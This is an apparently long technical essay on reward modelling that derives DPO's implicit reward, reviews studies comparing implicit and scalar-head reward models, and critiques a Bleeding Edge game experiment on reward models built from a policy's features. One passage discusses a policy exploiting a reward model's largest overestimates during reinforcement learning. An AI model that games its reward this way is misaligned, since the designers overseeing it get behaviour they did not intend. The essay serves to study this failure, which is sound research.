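The derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let $x$ be the starting point (a prompt, or the first image of a game), $y$ the behaviour that follows, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

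where $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

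Suppose the fine-tuned policy takes each of the island's three exits a third of the time, and the rewards are 2.0 for left, 0.5 for middle and 0 for right. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy goes left, middle and right with probabilities 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, it goes left 94% of the time.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

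The first term is the implicit reward. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.79 for the left exit and −0.71 for the middle one, and adding $\log Z = 1.21$ recovers the original 2.0 and 0.5. For a language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because the sum covers every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

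$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO puts the network being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The trained network is both a reward model and the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. This does not restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove that, under mild assumptions, any given reward matches some policy's implicit reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

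### An example with two short answers

A user asks which exit to take. People prefer the answer "Go left" to "Try the middle". The table gives made-up log-probabilities for each token before and after training, with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Token | Reference policy | Trained policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.15 |
| left | −1.6 | −0.7 | 0.45 |
| (end) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
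| **Whole answer** | **−3.0** | **−1.8** | **0.60** |
| Try | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.20 |
| the | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| middle | −1.1 | −2.5 | −0.70 |
| (end) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **Whole answer** | **−2.5** | **−4.3** | **−0.90** |

The implicit rewards of the two answers differ by 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer "Go left" is again 0.82. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero. The reference policy assigned a higher probability to "Try the middle", but subtracting its log-probabilities removes this and any other bias the language model already had from the reward.

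A positive implicit reward means only that training made the answer more probable. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward over the reference policy's answers can never be positive. In the island example, this average is −0.37. Even preferred answers can have negative implicit rewards, particularly if the reference policy has already been trained to imitate them.

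### When the starting points differ

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels if the two runs start in different places. Suppose every route from a ledge ends in the sea and earns −3. No route is better than another, so the best policy matches the reference policy, and every run from the ledge has an implicit reward of zero. A run from the usual start to the middle exit earns 0.5, but its implicit reward is −0.71. The implicit reward model therefore ranks falling into the sea from the ledge above reaching the middle exit.

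Comparing runs from different starting points also distorts training. If the designer prefers the run to the middle exit only because it had the better start, the DPO loss still raises the probability of that run. A scalar head can represent this difference by giving every run from the ledge a low score. An implicit reward model would need an extra output to estimate the missing term.

### Many steps and a random environment

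The first derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) extend it to individual steps. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward, minus KL penalties, that the best policy expects from situation $s$. If each action has only one possible result, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Summing the log-ratios over a run cancels every value except the first and the last. If the run is over, the last value is zero because no reward is left to earn, so the sum is the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. When the two runs being compared start from the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels too. If a clip stops partway through a run, the final value remains, so the implicit reward also counts how promising the last state is.

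Each step therefore has its own implicit reward, even though people judged only whole responses. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put a wrong salary and a wrong position into a correct summary of a job-offer post. The trained model gave lower rewards to the tokens with these errors and similar rewards to the rest. The researchers call this evidence qualitative. *Se-DPO* (2026) also measured implicit rewards token by token, and found that the tokens with the largest rewards during training were only partly the same as those with the largest rewards at the end.

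Text generation satisfies the assumption about results, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. Many other environments do not. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the term that randomness adds to the total reward:

$$\sum_t \left(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right]\right)$$

Luck can change a run's true reward without changing its implicit reward. For example, suppose a rope bridge breaks half the time, and a run is worth 2.0 if the bridge holds and nothing if it breaks. The average is 1.0, so luck adds 1.0 when the bridge holds and subtracts 1.0 when it breaks. Both characters may have pressed the same buttons up to that moment, which gives them the same implicit reward. If the rest of the path involves no choices, the implicit model predicts even odds between the two runs, but under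 the true rewards the designer would prefer the successful run 88% of the time.

The paper's agents solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The code determines the output, so the luck term is zero. The training loss adds up log-ratios only for the tokens that the language model wrote, leaving out the text that the tool returned. In a conversation, the luck term can be nonzero because a user could reply to the same message in many ways.

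Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the normalising terms cannot cancel in tasks with several turns, because they depend on the current situation. This claim is too broad, since the intermediate terms do cancel in environments without randomness. Their method instead penalises changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs. This makes the normalising term the same at every step, but longer runs contain it more times, so Shi and colleagues also divide by a measure of length. The resulting loss gives earlier steps more weight. They describe it as a good approximation and say that no loss can be exact in every changing environment.

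Another solution is to assume instead that people judge runs by regret, as Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues do in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). Regret averages over luck, so the designer would not blame the character for a broken bridge. Their version rewards varied behaviour instead of penalising distance from a reference policy, and in it an action's log-probability is proportional to its advantage, the negative of its regret. The loss therefore works in random environments, provided that people do judge by regret. On simulated robot-arm tasks with image inputs, the method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same substitution with a KL penalty.

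### Early signs that implicit rewards generalise less well

An implicit reward model has no new random head that could damage the backbone's features early in training, so it might score unfamiliar behaviour better. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) left the question open, but had one encouraging result about policies. They trained policies on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward.

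*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested how well explicit and implicit reward models rank other people's answers. Both kinds were trained from three language models with two to seven billion parameters. On new examples from the training collection, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons between them, which is practically a tie. On five other collections, it won more than 90%. When the data shifted in this way, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

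They also used each kind of reward model to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy trained with explicit rewards beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with implicit rewards. However, the two kinds of reward model were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, so they differed in more than how they computed the reward.

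### The controlled comparison

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed these differences in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, using the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and learning rate. They trained all the weights for five passes through the data. Both kinds reached similar training losses and more than 99% accuracy on the training pairs. The explicit model computed its score with a linear head at the end of the response, while the implicit model used $\beta$ times the log-ratio, with $\beta = 0.01$.

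The researchers trained one set of models on 2,000 chat comparisons from the UltraFeedback collection and the other on 1,000 comparisons of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. Each test had 200 pairs. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the chat answers to change the wording but not the meaning. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six language models and three random seeds, where guessing would score 50.

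| Test | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Same answers, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Same answers, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Same answers, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
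| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on surface wording than explicit rewards do. The chat-trained explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on every version of the chat answers. But paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by 6.5 points, almost the same as the implicit models' 6.7, and translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the implicit models. Rewording therefore did not widen the gap. The researchers reply that even ordinary test answers differ in wording from the training answers while resembling them in meaning. That is plausible, but a general weakness of implicit models on new chat answers would produce the same figures.

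The models trained on maths give stronger evidence. On RewardBench maths, which Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording, the explicit models were almost perfect while the implicit models scored close to chance. However, the two maths datasets may differ in more than wording. The implicit models also did better than the explicit ones on this same test when both had been trained on chat.

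Implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training, so the results do not support a general rule that a scalar head is better on unfamiliar inputs. Razin and colleagues leave it to future work to study the cases where implicit models do better.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording more cleanly. The researchers took 80 prompts that ask whether the language model agrees with a statement, and always labelled the agreeing answer as preferred. They used only four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: never". Both the explicit and the implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When the answers were reworded, as in "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about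 2%.

A score so far below 50% means the implicit models scored the disagreeing answer higher almost every time. The paraphrases may have contributed. The new agreeing answers begin with "My", as did half of the rejected answers in training, so training had probably made that opening less likely. Wording still caused the failure, but ordinary paraphrases would rarely overlap with the rejected answers in this way.

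### Why the wording matters

The theory assumes a frozen backbone and, for its main result, answers of one token. Suppose that, after some prompt, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. People prefer "yes" to "no". The action head has a separate set of weights for each token, so a training step raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the other two alone. The head then converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As a result, the log-probabilities change in these proportions:

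| Token | Change in raw score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | +0.8 |
| sure | 0 | −0.2 |
| no | −1 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0 | −0.2 |

"Sure" means the same as the preferred answer, "yes", but it loses reward because training shifts some of its probability to "yes". It loses exactly as much as "nope", so the implicit reward model gives the two the same reward however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that this tie holds for any pair of one-token answers that did not appear in training, whatever the backbone's features are.

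With a scalar head, the same training step changes the score of another answer in proportion to

$$h_{\text{other}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $h$ is the list of features for a complete answer. If the features of "sure" resemble those of "yes" more than those of "no", its score rises. The scalar head can therefore generalise to words it never saw in training, but only if the backbone gives answers with similar meanings similar features.

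For longer answers, the implicit reward depends on the features before every token as well as on which tokens match. Training on a preferred answer can then lower the reward of a paraphrase, especially where the two use different words that fit equally well. The proof does not directly cover the experiments, which used trainable backbones and answers of normal length.

### Explanations that failed

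Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This counts against one rival explanation, that implicit reward models have a harder task because raising the reward of a correct answer also makes the policy more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. To score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the policy's chance of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a chance of one in a trillion need rise to no more than about one in 45 million.

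Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%. When asked to write a route, the implicit model produced no valid ones. A model therefore doesn't always need to be able to generate correct answers in order to rank them. They acknowledge that the difficulty of generating answers could still explain why some policies trained with DPO do worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

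The gap could also have arisen because implicit rewards use features from the middle of a response, where its meaning is incomplete, or because they subtract the reference policy's log-probability. To test this, the researchers trained an explicit model on the average of the features at all tokens, and an implicit model without the reference term. The gap remained in both cases, although they ran this check only on Llama 3.1 8B.

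They also tried a third kind of reward model, which keeps the action head but asks the language model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Trained on chat, it ranked 71.4% of new chat pairs and 66.7% of paraphrased ones correctly, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. It used a different loss, so the comparison is less tightly controlled. Still, the result suggests that the problem comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own words rather than from the action head itself.

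### What this means for a scalar head

In the main experiment, the two models in each pair started from the same language model and fitted the same comparisons almost perfectly, yet their accuracy on new comparisons differed by more than 40 points in one test. How engineers read the reward from a network can therefore affect generalisation even when the starting weights are identical. Saying that a reward model "starts from the policy" leaves out this choice. The experiment cannot show whether starting from a policy helps, because all its reward models did.

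Later benchmark results are consistent with the chat findings, but less informative. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, implicit rewards from a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4, while two explicit reward models of similar size averaged 70.0 and 61.9. All three had different training data, and the explicit models were built on other language models, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the head.

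In a game, the equivalent of a paraphrase would be a run that reaches the same exit with different button presses. An implicit reward model might give such a run a low score because those presses had become less probable, while a scalar head could use features that show where the character ended up. This is only an analogy, since Razin and colleagues tested language models, not game agents.

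## The claim about out-of-distribution behaviour and its test in a video game

Jelley and colleagues make the claim in an appendix on their general method. They write that a reward model made by replacing the policy's action head with a scalar head benefits from pretraining and can "share the same knowledge as the agent to reduce out-of-distribution behaviours". In a more cautious passage in the main text, they hypothesise that shared knowledge helps the reward model tell behaviours apart, but they do not mention out-of-distribution behaviour.

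They do not explain how shared knowledge would make strange behaviour rarer. The argument seems to need four premises.

1. The policy's features carry the information that the preference depends on.
2. These features stay informative in the situations the agent gets into during reinforcement learning.
3. The reward model therefore makes fewer errors in those situations.
4. Fewer errors leave the policy less to exploit, so training produces less out-of-distribution behaviour.

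The first three premises are about the reward model and its inputs. Only premise 4 is about what the agent does.

We have good reason to hope that premise 2 holds, because the policy learned its features from far more varied play than the designer compares. If some human players hopped along walls, predicting their actions required features for wall-hopping. The reward model inherits those features even if no compared run includes a hop, while a reward model that starts from random weights has only the comparisons to learn from. But this advantage extends only as far as the human data, and reinforcement learning can take the character to places where no player went.

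Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Suppose one of the backbone's features is nonzero only when the character is on a wall, which never happens in the runs the designer compared. The comparisons then produce no gradient for the scalar head's weight on that feature, so the weight keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if there is an L2 penalty. The backbone can detect wall-hopping, but the weight does not reflect whether the designer likes it.

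Shared features can also bring shared errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open-weight reward models and found that their values varied with the language model they were built on. Those built on Llama favoured "agency", and those built on Gemma favoured "communion".

Premise 4 depends on what kind of errors remain. Suppose one reward model overrates 100 out of 1,000 behaviours by 0.1 points each, and another overrates a single behaviour by 5 points. The second has half the average error, but a policy that finds the overrated behaviour can gain far more reward from it. Reinforcement learning optimises the policy for high scores, so the largest overestimate within the policy's reach can matter more than the average error.

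### The source of the claim

Jelley and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues for both statements. Ziegler and colleagues give one reason for starting the reward model from a pretrained language model, which is that it "needs to understand language". This is premise 1 applied to text. The reason is sensible, but they offer it to explain their design, not as a finding.

Their experiments could not have produced such a finding, because none of them compared starting networks. The researchers varied the number of human labels, from a few thousand to 60,000. They also varied whether people gave the labels before or during reinforcement learning, and whether the policy first learned from human-written summaries.

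Ziegler and colleagues do warn that a reward model trained on the original language model's text faces a large distribution shift if the trained policy writes very differently. However, the remedies they propose are the KL penalty and fresh labels on the current policy's text.

In a direct test of fresh labels, human judges preferred summaries from a policy trained with labels collected throughout training to those from a policy trained with the same number of labels collected at the start. They preferred them for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) For two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the timing of the labels made almost no difference. The reward models being compared started from the same network, so these results concern the timing of the labels.

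The passage closest to the claim is about a design in which the reward model and the policy share weights. Ziegler and colleagues hoped this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation, but they could not make it work. In the design they used, the two models started from the same weights but did not share them during training.

The citation therefore supports premise 1 as a reasonable design choice. It provides no evidence that starting from the policy reduces out-of-distribution behaviour.

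### The game and the agent

Jelley and colleagues ran their own experiment in *Bleeding Edge*, a 2020 Xbox game in which two teams of four fight on a map of three islands. Each character starts at one of four nearby points on its team's small island and has to reach one of three jump pads that throw it onto the main island. These jump pads correspond to the exits in the simplified island game.

The policy has 103 million weights and receives ten screen images a second, with no map or coordinates. It was pretrained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, from 71,940 individual recordings of 8,788 matches. In 1,000 test runs, the pretrained policy reached an exit 56% of the time and favoured the middle exit, as human players do. A character that acts at random does not reach any exit.

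Jelley and colleagues think the failures are probably due to differences between the recordings and the test runs. The recordings featured all thirteen of the game's characters, but the test runs used only the Ninja. In the recordings, the policy could also use earlier images, while each test run began with none.

The researchers then continued imitation learning on 300 successful runs by the Ninja, 100 to each exit. The fine-tuned policy reached an exit in 89% of its runs and used the three exits more evenly.

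The researchers recorded 2,400 runs of the fine-tuned policy, using 1,000 to train reward models and 1,400 to test them. The preferences came from a simple rule rather than from people. It ranked runs to the chosen exit first, then runs to another exit, then runs that reached no exit. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. The researchers applied the rule once with the left exit as the chosen one and once with the right.

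The rule compared every possible pair of runs, so $M$ runs produced at most $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons. All 1,000 training runs produced about 500,000 comparisons. A set of 100 comparisons needs only about 15 runs, of which four or five would typically reach the chosen exit.

### How accurately the reward models predicted the preferences

Reward models using the fine-tuned policy's features passed 90% accuracy on the test runs after about 100 comparisons and reached 100% with 500,000. The researchers estimate that 100 comparisons would take a person less than an hour. That seems right, since watching 100 pairs of ten-second runs takes about 33 minutes, but a person would make some mistakes, unlike the rule.

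For comparison, they trained reward models on random features. A fixed set of random weights turned each screen image into 512 numbers, and a trainable head of the same design turned those numbers into a score. Reward models with the policy's features did better at every training set size, from 50 comparisons to 500,000. The accuracy of the random-feature models also varied widely.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but parts of the rule that produced the labels are easy to learn, so it is more useful to compare the 90% with what simple scoring rules would achieve. The table gives rough estimates of their accuracy, assuming that 30% of runs reach the chosen exit, 60% reach another exit and 10% run out of time, which is close to what the fine-tuned policy did. The estimates also assume that runs to different exits take equally long on average.

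| What the score depends on | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50 |
| Only which exit the run reached, if any | 77 |
| Only run length, with shorter runs scoring higher | 82 |
| Only run length, with longer runs scoring higher | 18 |

Run length is easy to detect with either kind of feature, because black images fill the rest of every short run. A reward model could therefore get about 82% of pairs right from run length alone, but it needs other information to pass 90%. The result for the left exit is good evidence that the policy's features contain information about the character's destination, and that a head can learn to use it from about 15 runs.

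The result for the right exit is harder to interpret. Of the fine-tuned policy's successful runs to that exit, 84% began at the bottom left of the island. Each run began at one of four points at random, so about a quarter of all runs began there. If 30% of all runs reached the right exit, then about a quarter of all runs both began at the bottom left and reached it, which means nearly every run from that point did so. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the starting point instead of the exit. By the same rough estimate, preferring runs from the bottom-left point, and then shorter runs, would rank about 96% of pairs correctly.

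This is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the preferred behaviour in the data but is not what the designer wants. It would be useless in reinforcement learning because the policy cannot choose where it starts. A reward model that relied on it would give every run from the bottom-left point the same bonus, whichever exit the character reached, and would otherwise teach the character only to hurry. The test would not reveal the problem because the test runs had the same imbalance as the training runs.

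The reward models with policy features that were trained on 500,000 comparisons reached 100% accuracy, which the cue alone could not achieve. Those trained on 100 comparisons scored about 90%, but their accuracy on the right exit does not show whether they had learned about the exit or the starting point.

### Why random features fell to 20%

With more comparisons, the reward models with random features generally became more accurate for the left exit but less accurate for the right exit, where accuracy fell to about 20%. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models may have overfitted to the spurious cue, learning to prefer short runs from the bottom-left starting point. They add that the policy's features made it easier to work out the true preference.

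The first half of this explanation is plausible. A starting point is easy to recognise from a single image, even through a random projection, because the opening images of all runs from that point look similar. An exit may be harder to recognise because the camera can approach it from many angles.

But the cue cannot explain an accuracy of 20%. The test runs came from the same policy and starting points as the training runs, so a cue that helped on the training runs should have helped about as much on the test runs and given a high score. Ordinary overfitting should have pulled accuracy down towards 50%, not far below it. Even if every run to the right exit took longer than every run to the other exits, preferring shorter runs would still rank more than 60% of the pairs correctly.

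A score of 20% means the models ranked four out of five pairs the wrong way round. That is close to the 18% in the table for a model that prefers longer runs, which could be a coincidence or may mean that something went wrong in fitting these models. Either way, the random features are a poor baseline here for measuring how much the policy's features help, because a reward model that used nothing but the black images should have scored about 80%.

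### How fair the comparison was

The two kinds of reward model differed in several ways at once. The policy's features come from a network trained on a little over a year of human play, while the random features come from a single untrained layer. Each step has 1,024 policy features but only 512 random ones. Each set of policy features also summarises the 32 most recent images, while each set of random features describes one image. The head joins all the steps, so it can still track changes over time with random features, but it first has to reduce each image to three numbers without using the earlier images.

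The comparison therefore shows that the policy's features are better than an unprocessed view of the screen, but not that they are better because they come from the policy. A network pretrained to recognise objects in photographs might have done as well, and so might a small convolutional network trained on the preference comparisons, like those that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games. An untrained copy of the policy network would also have been a useful baseline, because it has the same structure and 32-image memory but has learned nothing from imitation.

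Choosing between exits is also a favourable test for premise 1, because a policy needs features for its destination to steer there. Preferences about style, such as moving like a cautious player, might depend on details that matter less for predicting the next button press.

The researchers' summaries of the result mostly stay within these limits. The paper lists "representation transfer" between imitation learning and preference learning among its contributions, which is premise 1. On the project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues say that starting from the pretrained agent lets the reward model capture preferences "much more accurately", which is also a claim about accuracy and not about strange behaviour. In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised the paper into a position paper on training agents the way language models are trained, and described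 the game study as a proof of concept.

### Training the agent with the reward model

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned policy with the reward models built on its own features. They used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes all the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's score. Each training session lasted 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, with an update after every 16 runs.

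For the left exit, all the reward models, fitted to between 100 and 500,000 comparisons, were good enough to train a character that consistently went left. Models fitted to more comparisons generally gave better results. Still, training took most of the 600 updates.

To speed it up, the researchers added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. The reward model scores the runs it was trained on, and the policy then imitates the best-scoring 20% before reinforcement learning begins. That is 200 runs when there are 1,000 training runs, but only three when the reward model was trained on 100 comparisons, which come from about 15 runs. The stage improved the results for every reward model.

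The right exit seemed equally difficult, but without preference fine-tuning the character reached it only about 40% of the time after a day of training. The researchers traced this to the fine-tuned policy, which rarely went right from the two right-hand starting points. Half of all runs began at those points, but they accounted for only 1% of the policy's successful runs to the right exit. If 30% of runs went right overall, the character went right in about six out of every 1,000 runs from those two points. About eight of the 16 runs in each batch began there, so at first there would be one such success in roughly every 20 batches. A character that always went right from the left-hand points and never from the others would succeed half the time, so 40% is not surprising.

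This failure is weak evidence about the quality of the reward model. REINFORCE can only strengthen actions that the policy tries, so successful runs would have been just as scarce with a perfect reward model. Preference fine-tuning helped because it made runs to the right exit more common before reinforcement learning began. With this stage and the reward models fitted to 500,000 comparisons, the final characters reached their chosen exit in nearly 100% of runs, whether it was the left or the right.

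So a reward model built from the policy can train a game agent to do what the designer wants. But the researchers report no reinforcement learning with the random-feature reward models, so we can't tell how much of the agent's success came from the reward model's starting network. The random-feature models might have trained the agent equally well even if they had been much less accurate, at least for the left exit, where a reward model fitted to only 100 comparisons was enough.

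Another experiment did change the reward model's starting network, but it also changed the policy, so it cannot separate their effects. Jelley and colleagues trained policies from random weights on the 300 chosen runs alone, fitted a separate reward model for each policy, and then ran reinforcement learning. The pretrained policy learned to go left much better than a policy of the same size trained this way, but it did worse at going right. The researchers say these results have high variance, and they attribute the pretrained policy's trouble with the right exit to the lack of variety in its runs.

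### How far the agent moved from familiar behaviour

The accuracy test covers premise 1 but hardly tests premise 2. All 2,400 runs came from the fine-tuned policy, so the test runs were new examples of the same kind of behaviour as the training runs. The policy changes during reinforcement learning, and premises 2 and 3 depend on the reward model's accuracy on the changed policy's runs, which the researchers do not report.

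Reinforcement learning in this experiment probably did not take the agent far from the reward model's training data. About 30% of the fine-tuned policy's runs already went to the left exit. Training made those runs more common, so it mostly narrowed the range of behaviour. In the workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues note that the agent becomes more specialised and less varied at every stage. They see this as a risk because a specialised policy can be brittle, but it also means that the reward model mostly scores runs similar to those it was trained on.

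The policy also had limited freedom to change, because only its last layers were trainable and its features stayed fixed. The researchers tried adding a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably for this reason. An experiment in which the policy barely drifts can show that a method works, but not that one starting network prevents drift better than another.

The right exit is a partial exception. The final right-going character went right from all four starting points, including the two right-hand ones, although the 1,000 training runs would have contained only about three that reached the right exit from those two points. The reward model must have scored such runs reasonably well, or reinforcement learning would have discouraged them. This suggests that a reward model with policy features can favour an exit even from starting points that rarely led to it in the training data. The evidence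 is indirect, though. Preference fine-tuning had already raised the number of right-going runs, and there is no equivalent experiment with another kind of reward model.

A second hint comes from an experiment on the variety of the agent's behaviour. Jelley and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and trained the pretrained policy with the reward models fitted to the fine-tuned policy's runs. The pretrained policy failed to reach an exit in 44% of its runs, compared with 11% for the fine-tuned policy, and it took more varied and less direct routes. The reward models therefore scored many runs that differed from those in the comparisons.

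The reward models worked well enough for the agent to improve. Its success rate rose for both the left and right exits, and the difference between them shrank. However, it learned more slowly than the fine-tuned agent and had a lower final success rate. Reward models fitted to more comparisons again gave better results.

This tests premises 2 and 3 under a mild shift. The game, character and starting points were unchanged. The fine-tuned policy also differs only slightly from the pretrained one, because fine-tuning made 1,500 small updates at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. The reward models' features were therefore close to those of the policy they were scoring.

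The lower final success rate also doesn't show that the reward models made more errors on unfamiliar runs. The pretrained policy began with fewer successes to reinforce, which would slow its learning even if every run were scored perfectly. The researchers could have settled this by measuring the reward models' accuracy on the pretrained policy's runs. This would have taken almost no effort, because the preferences came from a rule that can label any number of new runs. They could just as easily have measured accuracy on runs collected at the end of reinforcement learning, and made both measurements for the reward models with random features.

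The study does not test premise 4. Testing it would have required reward models with different starting networks, a policy with enough freedom to exploit them, and a count of how often each resulting agent behaved strangely. The researchers report how often the agent reached its exit, which would reveal a severe failure but not subtler odd behaviour, such as spinning the camera on the way there.

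### Recovering from a missed exit

One observation in the study does concern behaviour outside the training data. The 300 chosen runs all led directly to an exit, but the researchers saw the fine-tuned character miss an exit, hit the wall behind it, then turn round and reach the exit. Characters trained from random weights on the same 300 runs kept running into the wall. They had never seen the view from the wall, and moving forward was the most common action in their training data.

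The likely explanation is that the pretraining recordings included players who missed an exit and recovered. Jelley and colleagues call the observation anecdotal. The policies trained from random weights also failed more often overall, in about 20% of runs compared with about 10%, which fits the same explanation.

The comparison shows a benefit of pretraining the policy. It is not evidence that a reward model built from the policy reduces out-of-distribution behaviour, because both characters had so far learned only by imitation, without a reward model. On the project's web page, Jelley and colleagues also present the result as a benefit of pretraining, in a separate section from the reward model.

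A run in which the character misses the chosen exit, hits the wall and turns back to reach it could make a good test of the reward model. The run is longer than a direct one, but the designer's rule still ranks it above every run to another exit because it reaches the chosen one. A reward model that had learned to recognise the exit should rank it the same way, even if its training data contained no recoveries. If the model had instead learned to favour short, direct runs, it would score the recovery too low, and reinforcement learning would then discourage a useful skill that the policy already had.

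## Starting networks compared in language models and agents

In the video game, the reward models used either the policy's features or random ones. Developers of language models have more choices, because they can start a reward model from the policy, an earlier or later version of it, or another company's model.

Early projects offer little evidence on which starting network is best. Stiennon and colleagues started the reward model from the same supervised model as the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported similar results whether the reward model started from the pretrained GPT-3 or from the supervised model. Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from versions of the chat model, on the grounds that a reward model without the chat model's knowledge might favour invented facts.

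Suppose a user asks for the opening hours of a museum that has closed for good. If the policy has information about the closure that the reward model lacks, the reward model might score an answer with precise but invented hours above a correct one. This is a good reason to use a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy. A stronger network from another developer would also meet that requirement, so this is not a reason to start from the policy's own weights in particular.

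### Which starting network predicts preferences best

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the starting network, the comparisons and the training settings. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including maths, safety and factual accuracy. In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

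Several of the starting networks come from the same pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Base. Meta trained it further to produce Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Allen Institute for AI produced Tulu 3 8B by training the base model with imitation learning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the best reward model from each starting network, all trained on the same set of about 350,000 comparisons.

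| Starting network | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after imitation learning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
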